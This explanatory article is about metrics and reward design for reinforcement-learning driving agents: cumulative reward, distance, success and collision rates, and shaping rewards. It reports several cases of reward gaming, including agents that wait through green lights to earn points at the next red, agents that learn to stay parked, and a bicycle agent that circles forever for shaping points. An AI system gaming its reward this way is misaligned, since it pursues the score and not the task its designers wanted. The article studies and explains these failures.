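# Evaluation metrics for driving reinforcement learning: cumulative reward, surviving distance, success rate and collision rate

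## How a driving agent is trained, tested and scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers in autonomous driving use this method to train software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle, and most of them do so only in simulation. Four metrics measure how well the software drives: the cumulative reward, the distance the vehicle drives before something ends the run, the share of runs that succeed, and the rate of collisions. All four depend on how the researchers set up the driving task.

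### The loop and the episode

The agent is the program that controls the vehicle. At each step, it receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action. The simulator then moves the vehicle and the traffic forward by a fraction of a second and returns a reward and a new observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes driving this way. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

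*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026), for example, trains its agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with ready-made towns. The agent receives 99 numbers twenty times a second. Of these, 64 are laser-scanner distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions ahead, 26 describe the planned route, five describe the traffic lights, and four describe the vehicle's own speed and controls. The agent responds with a steering angle, a throttle setting and a brake setting. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of terms for progress, route following, a speed that suits the bend, smooth control and obeying signals. Reaching the goal adds a bonus, a collision subtracts 60 points, and running out of time subtracts 10.

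An episode, or run, is one drive from a start state to whatever ends it. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, compares episodes to plays of a game or trips through a maze, which end at a terminal state. A driving episode can end in several ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists 58 papers that end the episode after a collision, 38 when the vehicle reaches the goal, 29 when it strays from the lane or road, 28 at a time limit, and 11 when it has barely moved for a set period.

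Whether a drive counts as a failure depends on the exact thresholds for ending an episode. In Saleem and Kim's tests, an episode ends when the vehicle comes within 3 metres of the last point on the route, when it collides, when it stays below 0.15 metres per second for 30 seconds without a red light, or after 250 seconds. Their training episodes follow stricter rules. At the hardest stage, an episode ends once the vehicle has been off the road for 0.9 seconds, whereas leaving the road does not end a test. The same driving could therefore count as a failure in training but continue to the goal in a test.

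The return, or cumulative reward, is the sum of the rewards in one episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step and T is the step at which the episode ends. Many algorithms maximise a discounted version, which multiplies each later reward by a higher power of a factor slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more. "Return" on its own means the undiscounted sum.

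### Training curves and tests of a finished policy

During training, an agent explores by taking partly random actions to find out which ones bring reward. A training curve plots the return, or some other measure, against the amount of training so far. It shows how quickly the agent learns, but it is a poor guide to how well the finished policy drives, because the policy is still changing and exploratory actions can spoil a good drive. To test the agent, researchers normally freeze its policy, switch off exploration and run the policy from a set of start states.

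Papers do not always separate training results from test results. Saleem and Kim report that their agent reached the goal on the longest routes in all twenty evaluation episodes run during training, compared with 5% and 10% for two rival systems. They tested finished policies only for their own system, with 100 episodes in each of eight towns, and it succeeded in 99% of runs in the town where it had trained. These later tests support the result for their own system, but the rivals' final performance remains unknown.

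Xie and Liu (2026) use a more careful procedure in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*. They trained four algorithms to cross a junction without traffic lights, running each five times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance events in a training run. They saved the policy at intervals, scored every saved version from 500 start states, and kept the version with the highest average discounted return. They then tested that version on 4,000 other start states. The new states are necessary because the version that scores best on one set is partly selected for its luck on that set.

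A test also has to let the agent's mistakes affect what it encounters next. A closed-loop test does this. If the agent drifts to the left, its next observation is from further left. An open-loop test only compares the policy's output with a recorded drive, so however badly the policy steers, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of one closed-loop benchmark, makes this objection to open-loop testing, and the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that such a test cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. The survey also lists a "collision rate" among the usual open-loop metrics, but this differs from a closed-loop collision rate because no vehicle drives the path that the policy proposes.

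Closed-loop tests differ in how the other traffic behaves. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), a research framework built on recorded traffic, lets the agent drive freely while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. These vehicles move realistically but cannot react to the agent. If the agent drives more slowly than the original human driver did, the car behind may run into it.

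### What the agent optimises and what the researcher reports

Researchers train the agent to increase its reward, then compute metrics from its driving. When a paper reports the return, the metric measures the same thing as the reward, but most papers also report metrics that appear in the reward only indirectly or not at all.

In the junction experiment, the reward falls when the vehicle comes close to other vehicles or its speed departs from 5 metres per second. The reward has no separate term for collisions, and Xie and Liu count them separately. Over 20,000 test runs per algorithm, policies trained with the deep Q-network algorithm had a higher average discounted return than those trained with fitted value iteration, but they collided 79 times, compared with 20. Collisions were so rare that they barely affected the average return.

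The same separation lets researchers compare agents trained on different rewards, whose returns are in different units. Charraut and colleagues trained one algorithm with three rewards and scored the resulting policies on the same metrics. Their "safety" reward penalises only collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The "navigation" reward adds a bonus for progress along the route, and the "behavior" reward adds further bonuses for speed and comfort. Despite the comfort bonus, the policies trained on the behavior reward scored 35 for comfort, against 57 for those trained on the safety reward. The rising return alone would not have revealed this difference. The researchers suggest that the incentive to drive fast outweighed the incentive to drive comfortably.

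Rewards often include a further complication, the shaping reward: extra reward that makes learning faster without being a wanted outcome in itself.

### Four metrics out of 95

The four metrics have short definitions:

- Cumulative reward is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one episode, which papers usually average over many episodes.
- Surviving distance is the distance that the vehicle drives in an episode before the goal or a failure ends it.
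- Success rate is the share of runs that meet a stated condition for success.
- Collision rate is the number of collisions divided by a stated amount of driving, which may be runs, kilometres or time steps.

Papers define success rate and collision rate differently. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) scores 500 test episodes for each training seed and counts a run as successful if the vehicle reaches the target lane without a collision. Saleem and Kim count a run as successful if the vehicle gets within 3 metres of the end of its route. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports collisions as a percentage of episodes, per 1,000 time steps and per kilometre.

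Delavari and colleagues found 95 evaluation metrics in the papers they surveyed. The number of papers they list under each common metric gives a rough idea of how popular the four are.

| Metric | Papers listed in the 2025 review |
|---|---|
| Reward or return | 54 |
| Success rate | 44 |
| Collision rate | 35 |
| Driving distance | 6 |

"Driving distance" is the review's nearest equivalent to surviving distance, and it is the least reported of the four metrics. None of the six papers that report it is listed under all three other metrics, so a reader can seldom compare all four within a single experiment. Eleven papers report the driving score, a combined metric that comes with CARLA.

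### An experiment with human guidance

In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), Wu, Huang and colleagues report reward, surviving distance and success rate for the same group of algorithms. They give no separate collision rate, but they define failure as a collision, so collisions affect all three figures.

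The researchers asked whether a human who takes over from a badly driving agent can help it learn faster. They first recorded human driving on a simulator with a steering wheel and trained a model to imitate it, because live volunteers would have behaved differently from one training run to the next. This model then took over from the agent when needed, under the same conditions and with the same random seeds for every algorithm.

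The agent is given two tasks in CARLA. In the left-turn task, it waits on a side road to turn left into a main road without traffic lights. The other vehicles start at 4 to 6 metres per second and do not yield. The agent controls only the accelerator and brake, while a conventional controller steers along a planned path of about 21 metres. In the congestion task, the vehicle is in a dense highway jam. The agent only steers, over about 80 metres, while a standard car-following model sets the speed. In both tasks, the agent receives two consecutive overhead images of the scene and acts every tenth of a second.

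The agent earns 10 points for completing either task and loses 10 for a collision. The left-turn reward also penalises any departure from 5 metres per second, and the congestion reward discourages frequent steering. The agent also receives a shaping reward of −10 points when the human model takes over.

The four main algorithms all build on TD3, a widely used method for continuous controls such as a pedal or a steering wheel:

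| Algorithm | Use of human guidance |
|---|---|
| Vanilla TD3 | None |
| HI-TD3 | The human model's action replaces the agent's, and the agent receives the takeover penalty |
| IA-TD3 | As HI-TD3, and training also rewards the policy for imitating the human model's actions |
| PHIL-TD3 | As IA-TD3, and training revisits human actions more often when they look better than the agent's own |

Wu and colleagues proposed PHIL-TD3. They trained each algorithm five times on each task, for up to 400 episodes, and plotted training curves for the average reward without the takeover penalty and for the surviving distance.

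They then tested each trained policy 50 times in each of six scenarios. Two scenarios repeated the training tasks, two added random noise to the policy's commands, and two added more vehicles and more types of vehicle. All policies used the same sequence of random seeds. The policies ran on the onboard computer of a small robotic vehicle, which exchanged data with CARLA over a wireless link. This checked that the policies could run on such hardware, but the traffic and collisions were still simulated.

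### Two invented policies

An invented example shows how the metrics can disagree. Suppose policies A and B each drive the same 1 km route 100 times. Some runs reach the goal, some end in a collision, and the rest stall, meaning that they run out of time because the vehicle stopped or made too little progress.

| | Runs that reach the goal (1,000 m) | Runs that collide (at 500 m) | Runs that stall (at 300 m) |
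|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Policy B | 75 | 2 | 23 |

Later sections score both policies.

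## Cumulative reward

The return depends on every choice the researchers made when they wrote the reward. Policies A and B show how much. Suppose a run earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a collision and scores nothing for a stall. The average returns are then:

A: (90 × 10 − 8 × 10 + 2 × 0) / 100 = 8.2

B: (75 × 10 − 2 × 10 + 23 × 0) / 100 = 7.3

Policy A is ahead because it reaches the goal more often, and its six extra collisions lose it too few points to cancel that advantage. If the penalty for a collision is P points instead of 10, A averages 9 − 0.08P and B averages 7.5 − 0.02P. The two averages are equal at P = 25, and B is ahead at any larger penalty. A car that never leaves the start stalls in every run, so it scores 0 whatever the penalty.

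| Collision penalty | Policy A | Policy B | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 25 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 400 | −23.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The ranking also depends on the penalty for a stall. If each stall loses S points, the ranking flips at a collision penalty of P = 25 + 3.5S. With Saleem and Kim's penalties of 60 points for a collision and 10 for running out of time, and 10 points for reaching the goal, A and B tie at exactly 4.0.

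Researchers mostly choose such weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) reviewed 19 publications and asked authors how they had arrived at their rewards. Researchers explained their process for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. A reward tuned this way also tends to favour the algorithm used during tuning, which is a problem when researchers later compare algorithms by return.

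### Discounts, averages and totals

With a discount factor γ, the discounted return is:

G_γ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary return. Eight of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely used γ = 0.99. The discount applies once per step, so its effect over a given time depends on the step length, which ranges from 0.033 seconds to 2 seconds in those eight papers. A reward 10 seconds ahead keeps 95% of its value with 2-second steps, but only about 5% with 0.033-second steps.

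On a long route, discounting alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose A and B both drive at 10 metres per second and act every tenth of a second, so that each either reaches the goal at step 1,000 or collides at step 500. With γ = 0.99, a point lost at the collision counts about 150 times as much as a point gained at the goal. Under the original reward of +10, −10 and 0, B now has a higher discounted return than A. Both returns are slightly negative, so both are lower than the parked car's.

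Knox and colleagues regard the discount as an aid to the learning algorithm and leave it out when they evaluate a reward, which is the usual view for tasks that end. Leaving it out is also safer when reporting results, because readers need the discount factor and the step length to interpret a discounted return, and papers often omit them. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

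Dividing the return by the number of steps gives the average reward per step, which a crash can change much less than it changes the total. One of the ten reward functions, for a roundabout in CARLA, gives up to 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at 5 metres per second. It subtracts 0.1 points per step, 10 points for a collision and 1 point for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues estimate that a clean drive of 125 metres earns 1,225 points over 250 steps, and a drive that crashes halfway earns 601.5 points over 125 steps. The crash roughly halves the total but lowers the average per step only from 4.90 to 4.81, because the agent collected points at the normal rate until it crashed.

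Total reward has the opposite weakness when most steps carry a negative reward. A long, careful drive then accumulates more penalties than a short one, and a crash that ends the episode prevents further penalties.

### Returns in different units

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten but does not change the ranking of the policies. The size of a return therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the reward function, and published reward functions differ in far more than scale.

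The driving simulator MetaDrive has a default reward, described in its documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, that adds the metres of progress at each step, the speed as a fraction of 80 kilometres per hour, and a final reward when the episode ends. The simulator highway-env usually combines one term for speed with one for collisions. Its developers deliberately omit a reward for keeping a safe distance because they expect an agent to learn this from the risk that the car in front may brake. Because the two simulators calculate reward differently, a return of 50 in one and 80 in the other would not show which agent drives better.

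The three rewards that Charraut and colleagues tested show the same problem within a single simulator. The safety reward subtracts one point for each serious fault, the navigation reward adds 0.2 points for each step with progress, and the behavior reward adds at most another 0.8 points per step for comfort and speed. Their test drives last 8 seconds, or 80 steps. A flawless drive therefore earns 0 points under the safety reward, 16 under the navigation reward and 80 under the behavior reward.

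A collision subtracts one point in all three cases, but it also ends the episode, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. The one-point penalty is therefore a poor measure of how much a collision lowers the cumulative reward. Under the safety reward, the agent has no future reward to lose, and even a parked car gets the maximum of 0 if no other vehicle hits it. Under the behavior reward, a crash in the first second can lower the total by more than 70 points, nearly all of them lost future reward.

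In Charraut and colleagues' tests, policies trained on the safety reward covered 79% of the distance the human driver covered in the same scene and collided in 2.2% of runs. Policies trained on the navigation reward covered 165% and collided in 1.8% of runs, while those trained on the behavior reward covered 200% and collided in 2.5%. The navigation policies thus drove more than twice as far as the safety policies without colliding more often, although each figure averages only three training runs and the collision rates differ little.

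### A reward dominated by speed

In the human guidance experiment of Wu and colleagues, the left-turn reward has this printed form at every step:

r = 10 (if the agent reaches the goal) − 10 (if it collides) − |v − 5|

Here v is the speed in metres per second, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. A stationary car is 5 metres per second below the target speed, so it loses 5 points per step. In 0.2 seconds it loses 10 points, as many as for a collision.

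A sensible driver often has to wait before turning across traffic that does not yield. Ignoring the time it takes to accelerate, a car that crosses the 21 metres at 5 metres per second without stopping earns 10 points, one that pulls out at the same speed and crashes scores −10, and one that waits two seconds for a gap and then crosses safely scores −90. Wu and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.95, but even with discounting, the two-second wait lowers the score by about 64 points.

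A training curve for this reward would mostly show how closely each agent kept to the target speed. If one in ten of an agent's successes became a collision and its speeds stayed the same, its average return would fall by 2 points. Standing still for a single step lowers the return by more than 4 points.

These figures apply only to the printed formula. Code often rescales the terms of a reward, and a factor of 0.01 on the speed term would raise the break-even wait from 0.2 seconds to 20. Wu and colleagues describe the steering term as discouraging steering, but it has a positive sign in the printed equations, which gives some reason to suspect that the agents received a different reward. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward or interpret its returns should check the released code first.

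### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues proposed testing a reward function by computing the returns of two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, then checking whether the returns agree with that ranking. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would prefer to leave the car parked.

The calculation was possible for nine of the ten closely studied reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows the estimates for five of them.

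| Task and length of route | Parked | Crash halfway | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, from the paper that introduced CARLA (1 km) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with points for speed (1 km) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a high-level planner (1 km) | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Driving among pedestrians (40 m) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction (20 m) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

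The first row shows how the mistake arises. The reward gives one point per metre of progress, so half the route earns 500 points, while the collision term subtracts only 0.00002 points for total damage. In the third row, the crash itself loses 50 points, but a parked car loses points every second for six minutes because it fails to match the desired speed.

Only the pedestrian and junction rewards pass the test. The pedestrian reward has a penalty that grows with the square of the impact speed. Knox and colleagues report −516 for the crash in that task, but their formula and assumed speed give −2,342, and their later results follow from the second figure.

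The estimates depend on assumptions about speed, route length and driving style, but most of the gaps are too wide for reasonable changes to those assumptions to close. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody, so six out of eight would be a fairer count for road driving.

All nine reward functions give the highest return to a drive that reaches the goal, so an agent that could always arrive safely would gain nothing by crashing. But the agents that researchers compare sometimes fail, and the wrong ranking matters for them because their average return depends on how the reward function scores one kind of failure relative to another.

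### How many crashes a reward allows

The two reward functions that passed could still set the price of a crash too low. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. They call this the indifference point. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, then at the indifference point:

G(parked) = p × G(goal) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

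Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(goal) − G(crash))

At this value of p there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers the whole route, of length L, and the crashed trip covers half of it. The distance driven per crash is therefore:

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

With returns of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, the break-even success rate p is 10/20, or 0.5. At that rate there is one successful trip for each crash, which on a 1 km route means one crash every 1.5 km. Any policy that crashes less often than that earns a higher return than staying parked.

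For a collision penalty of P, the same calculation gives a break-even distance of P/10 + 0.5 km per crash. At P = 25, where policies A and B swap ranks, this is only 3 km. A break-even distance of 100,000 km would require a penalty of about a million points, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The break-even distance also grows with route length. With the original reward of +10, −10 and 0, it is 15 km per crash on a 10 km route, so copying a reward to a task with a different route length changes how often a policy can crash and still break even.

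For the two reward functions that passed the first test, the formula gives 0.11 km per crash at the junction and 1.02 km among pedestrians. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with an estimate for drunk teenage drivers. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for those over the legal blood alcohol limit. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would reward driving more than parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

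The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, and a kilometre made up entirely of junctions or crowds is harder to drive than an average kilometre of road. These differences could plausibly explain part of a gap of 2,000, but hardly all of it.

Knox and colleagues also suggest setting the weights in a more principled way, by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues found no driving agent trained on such a reward.

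### The risk of an agent that never moves

Low collision penalties help keep an untrained agent driving while it learns. Such an agent crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it learns to stay still. It then gathers no more driving experience and never improves. For policies A and B, this problem begins above a penalty of 375 points, where a parked car has a higher return than either policy.

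Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think the reward should therefore be lenient. How low the penalty must be to get an agent moving depends on how well it currently drives, whereas the reward is supposed to define the task, which stays the same as the agent improves. They recommend fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on the road and dealing with the learning problem separately. Researchers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value during training.

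This answer is persuasive about reporting. Researchers can compute a finished policy's return with the true penalties, whatever penalties the agent trained on. Whether an agent can learn well under a realistic penalty is a separate, empirical question. Knox and colleagues ran no training experiments and left that question to future work.

### A reward built from the metric

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, started from the metric and designed the reward to match it. Their metric was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. They wanted a perfect drive to earn both the highest possible return and the highest possible score. Their reward at each step is:

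r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the agent completed during the step. Each factor p is 1 while the agent obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 while it breaks the rule. A major infraction ends the episode, and T is an extra penalty applied then, equal to 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

The whole route is worth 100 points, and no behaviour can earn more. This closes a loophole that the researchers found when they trained Roach, an earlier agent for CARLA. Roach's reward adds terms for speed, position and heading, and gives the agent points at every step for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones, so some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect more points at the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as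 they approached a green light.

In the first comparison, Jaeger and colleagues trained the same algorithm on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded driving steps used in each update of the network. The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
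| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batches, the agents trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, where they collected points for good position and heading that the CaRL reward does not give. An agent can therefore learn not to move even without a heavy collision penalty.

The researchers then increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch size to 16,384. The resulting agent scored 64 on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. Two earlier reinforcement learning agents, Roach and Think2Drive, scored 22 and 7 in the researchers' own reproductions. A planner with hand-written rules and extra information about the hazards on each route scored 73.

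The reward accounts for only part of the 42-point lead over Roach, because the final agent also had far more data, different training settings and a wider view of the road. It is fairer to compare the best result for each reward in the table, 38 against 34. The main benefit of the simpler reward was that it kept working at a larger training scale.

The return and the metric can agree even if both treat crashes badly. If policies A and B break no minor rules, A has an average CaRL return of 94.5 and B has 82.9, and the terminal penalty T would have to exceed 195 to put B ahead. A car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' first test. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that, early in training, the agent would not lose points for starting to drive.

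A perfect drive maximises both the cumulative reward and the driving score, but the two metrics can rank imperfect policies differently. This is because the first collision ends the episode in training, while each infraction lowers the driving score by a further factor. The reward also doesn't favour faster trips. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to create urgency during training, so a fast drive and a slow one can have the same undiscounted return.

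They also tested the method on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Its score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, and falls to zero after a serious fault. The agent scored 91.3 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The researchers then trained a second version with twice the data and a reward that copied the weights in nuPlan's score. The scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of the best rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic, although the extra data may explain some of the gain.

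The rewritten reward made driving worse in CARLA. A stationary car can earn its points for speed, comfort and time to collision, so a CARLA agent can learn to stay still. In nuPlan, the car begins each run moving at the human driver's speed, and replayed vehicles may hit it if it stops, so the agent has to learn to drive. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this reward only to researchers seeking the highest possible nuPlan score.

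## Leaving shaping rewards out of the reported reward

Few driving rewards follow a metric as closely as the one Jaeger and colleagues designed. Most mix task reward, which measures wanted outcomes such as arriving without a crash, with shaping reward, which only helps the agent learn. For example, a point for every metre of progress gives an untrained agent feedback long before it first reaches the goal. Researchers who report a return have to decide whether to count the shaping reward, and their choice can change which agent scores higher.

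The reward that the agent receives at each step is:

r_train = r_task + F

Here F is the shaping reward. Adding up the steps of an episode gives:

G_train = G_task + (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard arrangement in the theory of shaping, in which researchers train the agent on the shaped reward but evaluate it on the original reward, whose sum is G_task. If a paper plots "reward" without specifying which sum it uses, readers can't tell which of the two they are looking at.

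### A progress bonus that changes the winner

Suppose that policies A and B gain 10 points for reaching the goal, lose 30 for a collision and score nothing for a stall. Suppose also that the researchers added 10 points per kilometre of progress to speed up learning. Policy A drives 946 metres on average and policy B drives 829, so their average returns are:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
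| Task reward | 6.60 | 6.90 |
| Progress bonus | 9.46 | 8.29 |
| Sum | 16.06 | 15.19 |

The task reward puts B ahead because it now penalises A's eight collisions heavily. The progress bonus favours A, which gets further on average, and it outweighs B's lead of 0.3 points. Any bonus above about 2.6 points per kilometre would do the same.

Whether progress should count depends on what the researchers want from the vehicle. A delivery robot that covers half its round has done something useful, so its designers could reasonably include progress in the task reward. But a passenger whose car crashes halfway has gained nothing from the first 500 metres. For a passenger car, the progress bonus is therefore only a learning aid, and A's total of 16.06 includes points that have no value to anyone.

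### Shaping that cancels out

A badly chosen shaping reward can spoil training as well as the reported reward. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching a goal to its right. If a designer adds 3 points for each step to the right, a step to the right earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining a point per round trip, and never reach the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

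Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains points for climbing and loses them for coming back down, so a round trip earns nothing. In the bicycle example, a step to the right still gains an extra 3 points, but a step back now loses an extra 3.

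The shaping rewards from a whole episode largely cancel. Without discounting, γ = 1 and their sum is:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. With a discount factor below 1, the discounted sum reduces in the same way to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

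The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the run starts, so it shifts the average return of every policy by the same amount if all policies start from the same states. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as T grows if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, shaping then preserves the order of all policies' returns, not only which policy is best.

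Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any shaping reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look optimal. Such a reward is not necessarily harmful, but it has no general guarantee of preserving the optimal policy.

### The potential at the end of the episode

Driving episodes end, so the final potential Φ(s_T) affects the cumulative reward. The progress bonus for policies A and B is potential-based, with γ = 1 and a potential of 10 times the number of kilometres driven. It still reversed the ranking, because a run that reaches the goal ends at a potential of 10, a crash ends at 5 and a stall ends at 3. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that such leftover terms are a problem because the agent can influence which state it finishes in, so the term depends on its actions.

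The usual solution, from Grzes (2017) in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. The last step then removes the whole bonus the agent has accumulated. In the example, this takes 10 points from a successful run, 5 from a crashed run and 3 from a stalled run, so the averages return to 6.6 for A and 6.9 for B. The rule has to cover time limits too, or stalled runs would keep their 3 points.

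*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) breaks this rule by keeping non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, which weakens the guarantee but is meant to speed up learning. This is reasonable for training, but it makes the shaped return unsuitable for ranking the finished policies.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) may have overlooked the rule in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, where they trained small race cars to complete a lap. The task reward is 1 point for finishing. The potential adds up scores for safety, progress and five aspects of comfort, such as smooth steering, and a crash sets it to zero. They state that this shaping preserves the optimal policy in undiscounted episodes because the potential depends only on the current state, but that is not enough if the final potential varies.

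In this formula, the potential at the end of an episode varies widely. It is 0 after a crash, at most 6.4 for a car that runs out of time after 90% of the lap, and at most 7 at the finish. Suppose one policy finishes half its laps and crashes in the rest, while another always runs out of time at 90%. Their average task rewards are 0.5 and 0. If every comfort score is at its maximum, the leftover potentials raise these averages to 4 and 6.4, which reverses the order. This contradicts the claim that shaping left the task unchanged, even though many people would prefer the car that never crashes. That preference is a reason to put a collision penalty in the task reward.

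This weakness affects the published comparisons only if it affected training. Each reward has its own scale, so Berducci and colleagues compared the agents on a separate metric. That metric gives 1 point for an episode with no safety violation, half a point for reaching the target and up to a quarter of a point for comfort.

Even with a zero potential at the end, shaping can distort the reported return if researchers train with discounted shaping and then publish an undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.99, each step of the shaping formula subtracts 1% of the new potential, which only a discounted sum makes up for. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second, acts every tenth of a second and has the same potential of 10 points per kilometre. The undiscounted shaping rewards add up to about −50 points over a successful 1 km run and about −12.5 over a run that crashes halfway. With shaping included,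 the successful run would score about −40 and the crashed run about −42.5, whereas their task rewards are +10 and −30. It is simpler and safer to leave the shaping reward out of the published return.

### A penalty for needing help

In the human guidance experiment, the shaping reward is a 10-point penalty the agent receives when the human model takes over. Wu and colleagues apply it only to the first step of each takeover. They reason that the takeover marks a situation the agent should have avoided, whereas the human is driving in the later steps.

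They left the penalty out of their training curves. The table shows what including it would have done, ignoring the speed and steering terms.

| Training run | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Guided agent reaches the goal with no takeover | +10 | +10 |
| Guided agent reaches the goal after two takeovers | +10 | −10 |
| Unguided agent reaches the goal | +10 | +10 |
| Unguided agent collides | −10 | −10 |

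If the reported reward included the takeover penalty, a guided run that reaches the goal after two takeovers would score the same as an unguided run that ends in a crash. The unguided agent, vanilla TD3, never receives the penalty because nobody takes over from it. Including the penalty would therefore lower only the guided algorithms' curves, regardless of how their runs ended.

Including the takeover penalty in the reported reward would also distort each guided algorithm's reward curve over time. The curve would rise as takeovers became rarer, even if the share of runs that reach the goal stayed the same. The number of takeovers shows how much help an agent needs, but it belongs in a separate plot.

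### A proof with a missing refund

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that the penalty is harmless even in training. Their appendix contains a proof that it is potential-based and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They define the potential of a state as:

Φ(s) = −10/γ if the state is unacceptable, and 0 otherwise

With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, an unacceptable state has a potential of about −10.53. Moving from an acceptable state into an unacceptable one gives 0.95 × (−10.53) − 0 ≈ −10, which matches the penalty. Moving between two acceptable states, the only other case the proof covers, gives 0, which matches a step without a takeover.

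It leaves out the step on which the vehicle returns to an acceptable state, where the formula gives 0.95 × 0 − (−10.53) = +10.53. If this happens one step after the penalty, discounting reduces the reward to exactly 10 points, which cancels the penalty. Any potential-based penalty must have such an offsetting reward because the sum telescopes. The training rule of Wu and colleagues has no offsetting reward, so the agent loses 10 points at each takeover and never gets them back.

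The unacceptable state itself raises a second problem. The theorem assumes that the human always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable, but the takeover replaces the agent's action. If the human drives well, the vehicle never enters the unacceptable state, so the next state has a potential of 0 and the formula gives no penalty. If the human fails to prevent the unacceptable state, the formula gives −10, but it also gives an offsetting reward when the vehicle recovers. The rule that Wu and colleagues used does not match the formula in either case.

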